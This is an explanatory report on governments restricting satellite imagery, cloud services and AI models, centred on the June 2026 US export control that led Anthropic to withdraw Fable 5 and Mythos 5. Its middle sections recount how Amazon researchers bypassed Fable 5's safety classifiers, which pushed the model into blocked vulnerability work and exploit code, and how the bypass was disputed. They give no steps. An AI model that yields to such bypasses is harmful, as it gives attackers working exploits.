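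The security argument is that a fresh image shows an enemy where aircraft are parked and whether the last missile hit. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepts this but told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem". He guessed that embarrassment explained the indefinite hold. A two-week delay probably is enough for aircraft and troops, which move. But radars and fuel tanks mostly stay where they are, and an old picture of a damaged one may still help an enemy decide whether to fire again.

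The hold probably denied Iran little. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from American companies. Iran published its own satellite images of more than a hundred strikes, and they appeared genuine when Washington Post reporters checked them against older Planet images and coarser European ones. The reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more damage than the public had known about. Several outlets reported that Iran also got images from China, and on May 8 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying them. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of places that American companies had stopped covering.

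Even with these substitutes, the hold may have left Iran with fewer images, or delayed them, because no other commercial operator covers the world as often as Planet. Journalists also bought single images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars and used coarser ones from Europe's Copernicus satellites. But they had no Chinese supplier or national satellite programme, so the hold probably hurt them more than it hurt the Iranian military.

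### How far the comparison with AI goes

Satellite images are easy to control because providers have customer accounts, keep logs and can withdraw access, and the same is true of hosted AI models. Planet kept supplying its core customers while restricting publication, and AI developers have likewise released some models only to approved partners. Satellite operators, however, need a licence that sets out in advance what officials may demand. American law has no such licence for AI developers, which is one reason officials turned to export law in June. A licence might not have restrained officials much, since during the Iran war they obtained a long and broad restriction on satellite images just by asking.

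People can reuse satellite images more widely than a model's answers. Everyone who buys an image of an airbase gets the same picture and can show it to others, so the operator has to control publication as well as sales. Buyers also keep their images, so the Post's reporters could go on using older Planet images during the hold. A model's users keep their old answers too, but most answers fit one person's question, and a new question requires the model again. Withdrawing a model therefore leaves its users with less than a satellite company's customers have in their archives.

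Delay is also a much better compromise for images than for AI models. A picture of parked aircraft loses most of its military value within days, so a two-week delay can protect soldiers and still leave a public record. Advice on breaking into a computer system stays useful until someone repairs the flaw. A two-week delay would also make help with payroll software come too late for the programmer in Toronto, who would have had to find another way to pay her staff.

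The hardest difference to overcome is that an order for a satellite image names a place and a time, while a request to a model can be anything a user can put into words. Officials can mark an area on a map, and the operator can reject every order for images of it without knowing why the customer wants them. This method is crude, as the restrictions on Gaza and southern Lebanon showed, but it is easy to carry out. A model's host has to judge what each request is for, as in the June dispute over requests to fix flawed code.

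## Cut-offs of cloud and software services before 2026

American officials limited satellite images of the Iran war mostly by asking companies to restrict them. Software and cloud companies have usually had less choice, because sanctions law forbids them to serve certain customers. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations that American companies may not deal with, and some sanctions cover whole territories, such as Crimea. Companies need a licence to make an exception, but OFAC also issues general licences, which anyone may use without applying. Four cases between 2019 and 2025 show what providers did when sanctions applied to their existing customers.

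### GitHub and Adobe, 2019

GitHub, a subsidiary of Microsoft, stores programmers' code in "repositories", which can be public or private. In late July 2019 it restricted accounts that it linked to Iran, Syria, Crimea and other territories under US sanctions. The sanctions on Iran and Crimea were already years old. Users kept most access to public repositories but lost their private ones and all paid services. They had no warning, according to TechSpot's *GitHub confirms it has blocked developers in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea*, which describes a Russian developer in Crimea who couldn't download his work after GitHub cut him off.

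GitHub's published rules say that, as the company understands the law, it can't let restricted users download or even delete their private code. The damage was probably smaller than this suggests, because programmers who use GitHub normally have a full copy of each project on their own computers. GitHub identifies restricted users from internet addresses, payment history and similar clues, and says it doesn't use nationality. A Canadian who travels to Crimea may therefore lose access until she leaves. Anyone flagged by mistake can appeal with proof.

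Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019) quotes Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, as insisting that the company did "no more than what is required by the law". GitHub then lobbied OFAC for permission to loosen the restrictions. In January 2021, about 17 months after they began, it announced a licence covering all its services in Iran. GitHub no longer names Syria among sanctioned territories, but it still restricts users in Crimea. Its AI coding assistant, Copilot, similarly may not be supplied to embargoed destinations without authorisation.

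Adobe, which makes Photoshop, gave more warning but applied its rule far more broadly. On August 5, 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13884, which blocked the property of the Venezuelan government and broadly prohibited Americans from dealing with it. The law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration Imposes Broad Sanctions on the Government of Venezuela* called this "not a full embargo". Two months later Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela at the end of October. It told PetaPixel (2019) that the order prohibited almost all business with individuals there. But Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) pointed out that the order covered the government's property, not dealings with private citizens.

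Adobe may have had trouble telling which users counted as part of the government, since the order's definition included state-owned companies and people acting on the government's behalf. Many companies were unsure how broadly the order applied, and some asked OFAC for guidance or a licence, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Unique Challenges for U.S. Companies*.

At first Adobe also said the order prevented it from giving refunds. Thacker (2019) reported in *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions* that within days Adobe promised refunds after all and exempted Behance, its site for artists' portfolios. The order had not changed, so Adobe had evidently read it more strictly than necessary at first. Around the deadline the government granted a licence for all the products concerned. Adobe promised to restore any lost access within a week and gave subscribers 90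 free days. The licence is some evidence that the order did affect part of Adobe's business, because OFAC can tell applicants when they don't need one.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. That May, the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft had not responded to a request for comment.

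Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His denial doesn't contradict what the staff said, since Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one person there lost his account.

A Microsoft vice-president, Hugh Milward, went further before British MPs in February 2026. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he attributes the decision to the court and compares the court to Parliament, whose own computer staff decide whether a member's email works. When one MP said that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions and that Khan was cut off as a result, Milward replied, "We did", then repeated that the court controlled its own users. Microsoft has since apologised to the committee for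 an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register. Milward's testimony therefore can't establish who closed the account.

In both versions of events, Khan lost his email because of American sanctions. If the court's staff closed the account, they may have done so for fear of losing Microsoft's services altogether, but there is no public evidence of this. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that Microsoft had changed its policy and had not suspended the accounts of four judges whom the United States had just sanctioned under the same order. So Microsoft seems to have had some choice about how to apply the sanctions.

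The dispute now matters less to the court because the United States put the whole institution on its sanctions list on October 9, 2026. *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reports that American companies have six months to end their business with it. However, OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) includes a general licence for certain transactions involving telecommunications and business software, so some services may continue.

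In September, before the new sanctions existed, ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court, according to the Russian trade publication CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). American sanctions can affect a Dutch company because the United States may also sanction foreigners who give material support to someone on its list. The court had reportedly chosen openDesk, an open-source alternative, to replace Microsoft's software, but a European supplier can't fully protect the court if that supplier also fears American sanctions. The Dutch government has discussed using the European Union's "blocking statute", which can forbid European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. Its foreign minister called this the "nuclear option". A company in ProcoliX's position would then risk American sanctions if it kept serving the court and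 punishment in Europe if it stopped.

### European sanctions on an Indian refinery

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Within ten days, Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara. According to the company's account in *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (Profit, 2025), employees lost Outlook and Teams without notice, and Nayara couldn't reach its own data although it had paid for its licences.

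Nayara sued Microsoft for breach of contract in the Delhi High Court. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) quotes Nayara as blaming Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the European sanctions. The objection has some force because EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in member states and business done in the Union, whereas Nayara is Indian and Microsoft's parent company is American. However, Microsoft's large European subsidiaries might have broken the law by helping to serve Nayara. Microsoft declined to comment on its reasons.

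The court issued a notice on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing (WorldECR, 2025). The interruption therefore lasted at most 12 days. The court closed the case and left Nayara free to return to court if the problem recurred, so it never decided whether European law had required the suspension. The sanctions stayed in force. In The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, a Microsoft spokesperson says the company was in talks with European officials, who may have reassured it.

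It is hard to say how much the suspension harmed the refinery. Nayara cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

| Provider and users | Legal trigger | Notice | Restoration | In dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: users in Iran, Syria, Crimea and elsewhere | US sanctions on territories | None | Iran after about 17 months; Crimea still restricted | Whether the law required GitHub to lock up private code |
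| Adobe: all accounts in Venezuela | US order against the government | Three weeks | Licence around the deadline | Whether the order covered private citizens |
| Microsoft: the ICC prosecutor | US sanctions on him personally | Unknown | None reported | Who closed the account |
| Microsoft: Nayara Energy | EU sanctions on the company | None, according to Nayara | Within 12 days of the sanctions | Whether EU law required the suspension |

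### Why providers cut off too many people

Providers can switch off an account in moments, but the time they took to decide varied widely. Microsoft acted within days of the sanctions on Nayara, Adobe announced its decision after nine weeks, and GitHub tightened its enforcement years after some of the sanctions began. Providers probably act faster when the rule clearly identifies the customer. The European list named Nayara, while GitHub had to work out which users lived in Crimea.

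The vaguer rules also led to the broadest cut-offs. Lawyers call it "over-compliance" when a company refuses more business than the law forbids. Adobe's plan for Venezuela is the clearest example. ProcoliX dropped a customer who wasn't yet on the list, and Nayara accused Microsoft of acting on a rule that did not apply. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes how Anthropic disabled two models for everyone in June 2026, although the order named only foreign nationals.

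Over-compliance makes commercial sense when each customer pays little. OFAC can fine a company that didn't know it was serving someone on the list. On the day it listed the court, OFAC also announced that a freight company would pay $175,015 for ten apparent violations, or about $17,500 each, in a case it considered non-egregious. A full Adobe subscription cost roughly $640 a year in 2019, so a customer with more than about a 4% chance of causing such a fine within the year isn't worth keeping, even before legal fees. Checking whether a designer in Caracas works for a ministry could easily cost more than her subscription brings in.

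Governments and courts can correct excessive cut-offs, but only if somebody pursues the matter. Nayara could afford to sue. Individual users of GitHub and Adobe mostly had to wait for the companies to obtain licences. The companies had reason to apply because they wanted the customers back, but a supplier with little to gain from a market has less reason to do so.

These four cases can't show how often any of this happens. Journalists tend to hear about a cut-off when it affects many people or a prominent customer, and especially when someone sues. They rarely hear about a provider that closes a few accounts to comply with the law. A provider that privately persuades officials to drop a request leaves no public trace, and the four judges who kept their email became news only because Khan had lost his. OFAC's list contains thousands of names, so providers presumably turn away or remove customers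 routinely. If most of those removals go no further than the law requires, over-compliance is much rarer than these cases suggest. It could also be more common, because a small firm that loses its accounts by mistake may quietly switch to another provider.

The sample is also narrow because the four cases involve only three providers, all American. Microsoft was the provider in two cases and owns GitHub, the provider in a third, so one corporate group may account for much of the apparent pattern. Still, these cases show that sanctions can interrupt a running service without warning and that a provider may misjudge what the law requires.

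### China's veto over TikTok

Governments outside the United States can also interrupt digital services. Europe could affect an American company's service to an Indian refinery, and China has used export controls to similar effect. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell its American business. Two weeks later, on August 28, China's commerce and science ministries added technology for personalised recommendations to their list of restricted exports. The new entry did not name TikTok, but it covered the algorithm that chooses which videos each person sees, so ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to sell it.

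In September ByteDance rejected an offer from Microsoft and proposed a partnership with Oracle, another American company, that would let ByteDance keep the algorithm. The listing was probably one reason, but American courts also blocked Trump's attempt to ban the app, and President Biden later dropped the effort. The events of 2025, after Congress had passed a law requiring a sale, are better evidence of a Chinese veto. The Associated Press reported that a deal was almost complete in April when ByteDance told the White House that China wouldn't approve it until the two governments had negotiated over tariffs. Under the agreement that closed in January 2026, a joint venture controlled by non-Chinese investors runs the American app and licenses the algorithm from ByteDance.

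China's rule restricted the transfer of the algorithm but not its use, and Americans kept receiving its recommendations throughout the negotiations. The rule therefore resembles a control on a model's weights more than it resembles the June 2026 order.

### Restrictions that companies choose themselves

AI companies have also cut off customers when no government was known to have ordered it. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China and other unsupported places that it would block their API traffic from July 9, about two weeks later. China had never been on its list of supported countries, so OpenAI was enforcing its own terms. The block didn't cover Microsoft, which sold access to the same models through its cloud and said its offer to customers in China had not changed, whereas a government could have ordered both companies to stop.

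Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it barred from its services any company more than 50% owned by firms based in China or another unsupported country, wherever that company operated. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state, and that they could use its models to improve competing ones through distillation. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's security and commercial motives are hard to separate, since preventing distillation also protects it from competitors.

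Companies also make such decisions about governments. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing press allegations. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that, like every company, "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers".

A company can lift its own restriction whenever it likes, but to lift one imposed by a state directive it needs a licence, a court ruling or a change of mind by officials. A company that sets its own restriction can also choose one it can enforce. Anthropic could ask business customers who owned them, but it couldn't quickly establish the citizenship of everyone who used Fable 5. Customers can hold a company to its contract when it acts on its own, but a company acting under an order can reply that the law left it no choice. Nayara sued on the ground that this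 defence didn't apply.

Over-compliance falls between a cut-off that a government orders and one that a company chooses. Trump's order required Adobe to stop dealing with the Venezuelan government. Adobe itself decided to cut off students and freelance designers too, though it would hardly have done so without the order. Officials may never have intended to exclude these users, but their exclusion was harder to challenge than a direct ban because the government could point out that its order did not cover them.

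## The June 2026 suspension of two AI models and the reviews that followed

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026, it went further than the government's order required, as Adobe had planned to do in Venezuela. But for the two months before that, Anthropic and American officials had decided together which organisations could use an earlier version of Mythos. Officials got one customer removed, apparently without affecting the others. They could do this because they knew the customers by name. That was no longer possible once Anthropic offered a version of the model to the public.

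### The partner list

In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine several of them into a complete attack without human help. The company thought it too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers found the same flaws.

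Herrera and Nolan (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen people on various sides for Fortune's *The week that changed AI*. They report that Anthropic first added about 40 American software companies in consultation with security agencies. Later in the spring it gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. According to The Washington Post, Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. By these figures, the total was a little over 210. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* gives a similar figure for early June, roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries.

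One of the late additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. Other reports identified the customer as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post reported that the affair damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was urging emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some of the causes of the June 12 order predated the dispute that triggered it.

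### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, a week before the launch. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a way of reviewing new models. They were to design classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". They were also to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Participating developers and the government would choose some of those partners together.

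The 30 days in the executive order come before release to trusted partners, so the public might have to wait considerably longer. News reports, including ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), have described the 30 days as a period before public release. A draft from May would have allowed 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

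The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined "covered" too narrowly. The order does not define the term. Because the tests are classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered.

Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing one. This limits only what officials may do under that section. It didn't remove powers that the Commerce Department already claimed under export law. The department used those powers, and many critics later accused the administration of breaking its promise within ten days.

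### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two products share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added filters, which it calls classifiers. It deliberately set them to block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AISI, spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

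During a call with White House officials about another subject on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this to two people familiar with Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. By their account, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking capabilities of every company's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

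White House officials asked the NSA to help assess the problem. The agency said it believed someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026), a WIRED report. On June 12, officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the models. The company did not, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

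Lutnick required a licence for foreign access rather than banning it outright. Under his letter, which Bloomberg (2026) obtained, Anthropic had to apply for one before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered Americans abroad as well as foreign nationals in the United States. The requirement took effect immediately, with no exception for allied countries or Anthropic's own foreign staff, and violations could bring criminal penalties. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived, it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

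Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. The same day, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and the criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office.

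Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. In a letter of June 26, he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Fable 5 remained restricted, although it was the version with the stronger safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

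On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had committed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The title of the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) summarizes these terms fairly. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

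Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but stops harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations, although no licence requirement remained, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

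### How serious was the bypass?

The two sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do some work on flawed software that its safeguards should have blocked, but they disagree about how much an attacker could have gained from this work.

Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its AI and crypto czar, on the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied on June 12 that the method had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass.

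Anthropic's second account, on June 30, added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right, a determined attacker could still have obtained everything in Amazon's report despite the order, and the order would fail the incremental-risk test that Hoefer describes.

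Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that Fable 5 had done what software defenders need a model to do, and that no one could meaningfully fix the supposed fault without making the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, notes that by her description the method did not unlock Mythos's most dangerous skill, linking several flaws into an attack. Anthropic chose her, so she isn't a neutral reviewer, but her record makes her hard to dismiss. She serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement had made matters worse. That may help explain the order, but it doesn't affect whether she read the report correctly.

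About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code similarly. Most signers had presumably not seen Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about what Amazon found.

The public evidence on Amazon's method favours Anthropic. Anthropic named the models it had tested, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, whereas the administration has published no tests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". However, CAISI's view is public only through Anthropic, and strong safeguards can still be broken. The NSA thought these could be, and it may have known of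 methods other than Amazon's. The five other companies remain unnamed, and it is unclear whether they had found bypasses themselves, as Fox Business reported, or had only called to express concern.

### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he had refused both. The government had then imposed the control "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reported. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that in its first call the government had given no details and had only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was easy to reach.

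Officials gave Politico a version that is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Anthropic probably wanted to see the evidence before withdrawing its best product, while officials wanted the withdrawal first. Whether Amodei's response was reasonable depends on how much officials had told him. A short pause would have been a modest request if they had given him Amazon's report and the NSA's opinion, but few chief executives would have agreed within 90 minutes if they had been told only of an unspecified threat to national security.

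Anthropic also says that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A person close to the company told Freifeld, of Reuters, the same. But a source close to Anthropic had earlier told Axios only that the company notified the government several times and that the government did not object. This is a weaker claim, because officials can decline to object without approving a release. The review framework did not yet exist, so there may have been no agreed way to give or refuse approval. Several Fox Business sources said the government had nevertheless told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June 2 order.

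### Why both models?

The letter gave a different reason from the one officials gave reporters. According to Freifeld, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. One of the rules he cited applies only when such a risk exists, as Mayer Brown explains, though the Harvard Law Review finds that rule an odd choice. An official told Axios that the department had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published that evaluation.

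A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards doesn't obviously explain a restriction on Mythos 5, which only chosen partners could use. Officials may have named both because they share a model, and Fable 5 without its safeguards would be much the same as Mythos 5. Or they may have been worried about the partners. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. If true, this would help explain the order, but neither the government nor Anthropic has confirmed it. The June 26 exemption also suggests concern about partners, since Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 first, and only for organisations on his list.

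| Claim | Who makes it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models needed a licence for every foreign destination and foreign person | Commerce, in its letter | Documented |
| Officials demanded withdrawal within 90 minutes | People close to Anthropic | One side only; an official describes hours of talks that morning |
| The government approved Fable 5's release | Anthropic and a person close to it | One side only; no approval is public |
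| Anthropic refused to fix the bypass | Sacks | A source close to Anthropic denies it |
| The bypass opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5 | Unnamed officials | Anthropic and Moussouris disagree; Amazon's report is unpublished |
| Five other companies raised concerns | Unnamed sources | Their names and findings are unknown |
| A group linked to China reached Mythos 5 | One news report | Unconfirmed |

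### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI announced its model GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said the government had requested the limited release and that it had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said he had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements. It also quotes a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which means the delay lasted at least 12 days.

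No order to OpenAI is known. The government got what it wanted by asking, as it had with Planet Labs during the Iran war, but this time it is hard to call the company's consent free, because OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best product for two weeks. Kessler came close to confirming the connection at the congressional hearing in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June 2 order (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal agreement.

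Over the summer the government developed a framework meant to replace this improvisation. In early July it was negotiating release standards with AI companies, according to Stan (2026), *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, which cited the Financial Times. At the end of the month, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, found it still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. An official then told CBS News that the text was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the administration declined to publish it. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing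 to release information about the framework.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. If the NSA published the level of hacking skill that worried it, a developer could train a model to score just below that level, and foreign governments would learn what American agencies fear. But these reasons do not apply to the review procedure. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish how long a review may last, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it.

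Secrecy also gives an advantage to companies that have seen the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. A large company that knows what reviewers look for can plan its testing and launch around the review. A start-up may not learn that its model is covered until after it has promised the model to customers. By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework.

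### Who chooses the trusted partners

Power over the partner list moved from Anthropic towards the government within about three months. In April Anthropic chose its first partners. Later in the spring it proposed 111 names for the government to approve, but could still add about 50 and tell officials afterwards. On June 26 the list was attached to Lutnick's letter as an annex, and he could remove any name. Under the June 2 order, developers and the government are supposed to choose partners together. The public does not know how the framework divides that choice, or what happens when they disagree.

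An organisation with early access to a model like Mythos can repair its systems weeks before its competitors, while a bank or hospital left off the access list may not know which flaws the others are fixing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, warns that a president could secretly give early access to his own party and deny it to the other before an election. The example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that politics has influenced any list so far. But without published criteria, it would be very hard for an excluded organisation to tell whether officials had good reasons for rejecting it.

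Allied governments are in a similar position. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the June 12 letter applied to Britain as much as to China. The exemption two weeks later restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations. RUSI notes that under the June 2 order the US government gets to see covered models before anyone else. It is unclear whether AISI may test such a model during the American review or must wait until it ends. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all among the questions that secrecy has left open.

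It is not publicly known what Washington has told its allies in private about future access. Anthropic apparently had only a few hours' notice on June 12, so allied governments may well have had none. An ally that uses an American model to protect its power grid therefore has to plan for losing the model at any time, or find out through diplomatic channels whether it has a private promise of continued access.

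Some of these details may become public as a result of the November midterm elections. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written after large Democratic gains, the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations of AI companies in the new year. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these are consistent with what they tell Congress and the states. Anthropic made several such commitments in June, including early access for government testers to its most capable models and dedicated computing power for government research. Legislators have proposed several laws on frontier models, but Congress had passed none as of early December.

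### An emergency power

Officials had to decide quickly on June 12. The model had been available for three days, hundreds of millions of people could use it, and the NSA thought that someone could remove its safeguards. If the NSA was right, attackers might have spent the weekend finding flaws that would take defenders months to fix. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress, which is otherwise one of the administration's harshest critics, both accept that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

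That argument supports a brief suspension much better than one of 18 days. In the first few hours, officials could not know whether other models could do the same things, but they could have found out within days by trying Amazon's method on Kimi K2.7, which needed no help from Anthropic. Each further day also kept the model from people who were repairing software, which is why the security professionals opposed the order. The government can answer that it could not responsibly restore Fable 5 until the new classifier was ready. But if the method gave attackers nothing new, the classifier was a poor reason to prolong the suspension. Neither side has disclosed how long the classifier took to build.

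A narrower order might also have been possible. For example, officials could have asked Anthropic to block all cybersecurity work on Fable 5 for a week, while letting the programmer in Toronto fix her payroll software. Such a filter would have been crude and would have missed some cybersecurity requests, but it would still have given the NSA time to investigate with far less disruption. There is no public evidence that officials considered this option.

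### Licensing in practice

The day after the order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to such a regime, though no single step created it. Conner wrote both this analysis and the Lawfare article on the framework, so they represent one expert's view. War on the Rocks and many other critics have reached related conclusions from different starting points.

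Under a licensing system, a company must ask permission before it acts, officials can refuse, and a company that goes ahead anyway faces a penalty. OpenAI's limited release looks like a request for permission, and Kessler's testimony comes close to threatening penalties. There is less evidence of refusal, since OpenAI got its permission within two weeks and no developer is publicly known to have had a release permanently refused. The administration can also point out that its order describes the reviews as voluntary, though one official undermined that defence in June by telling Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.

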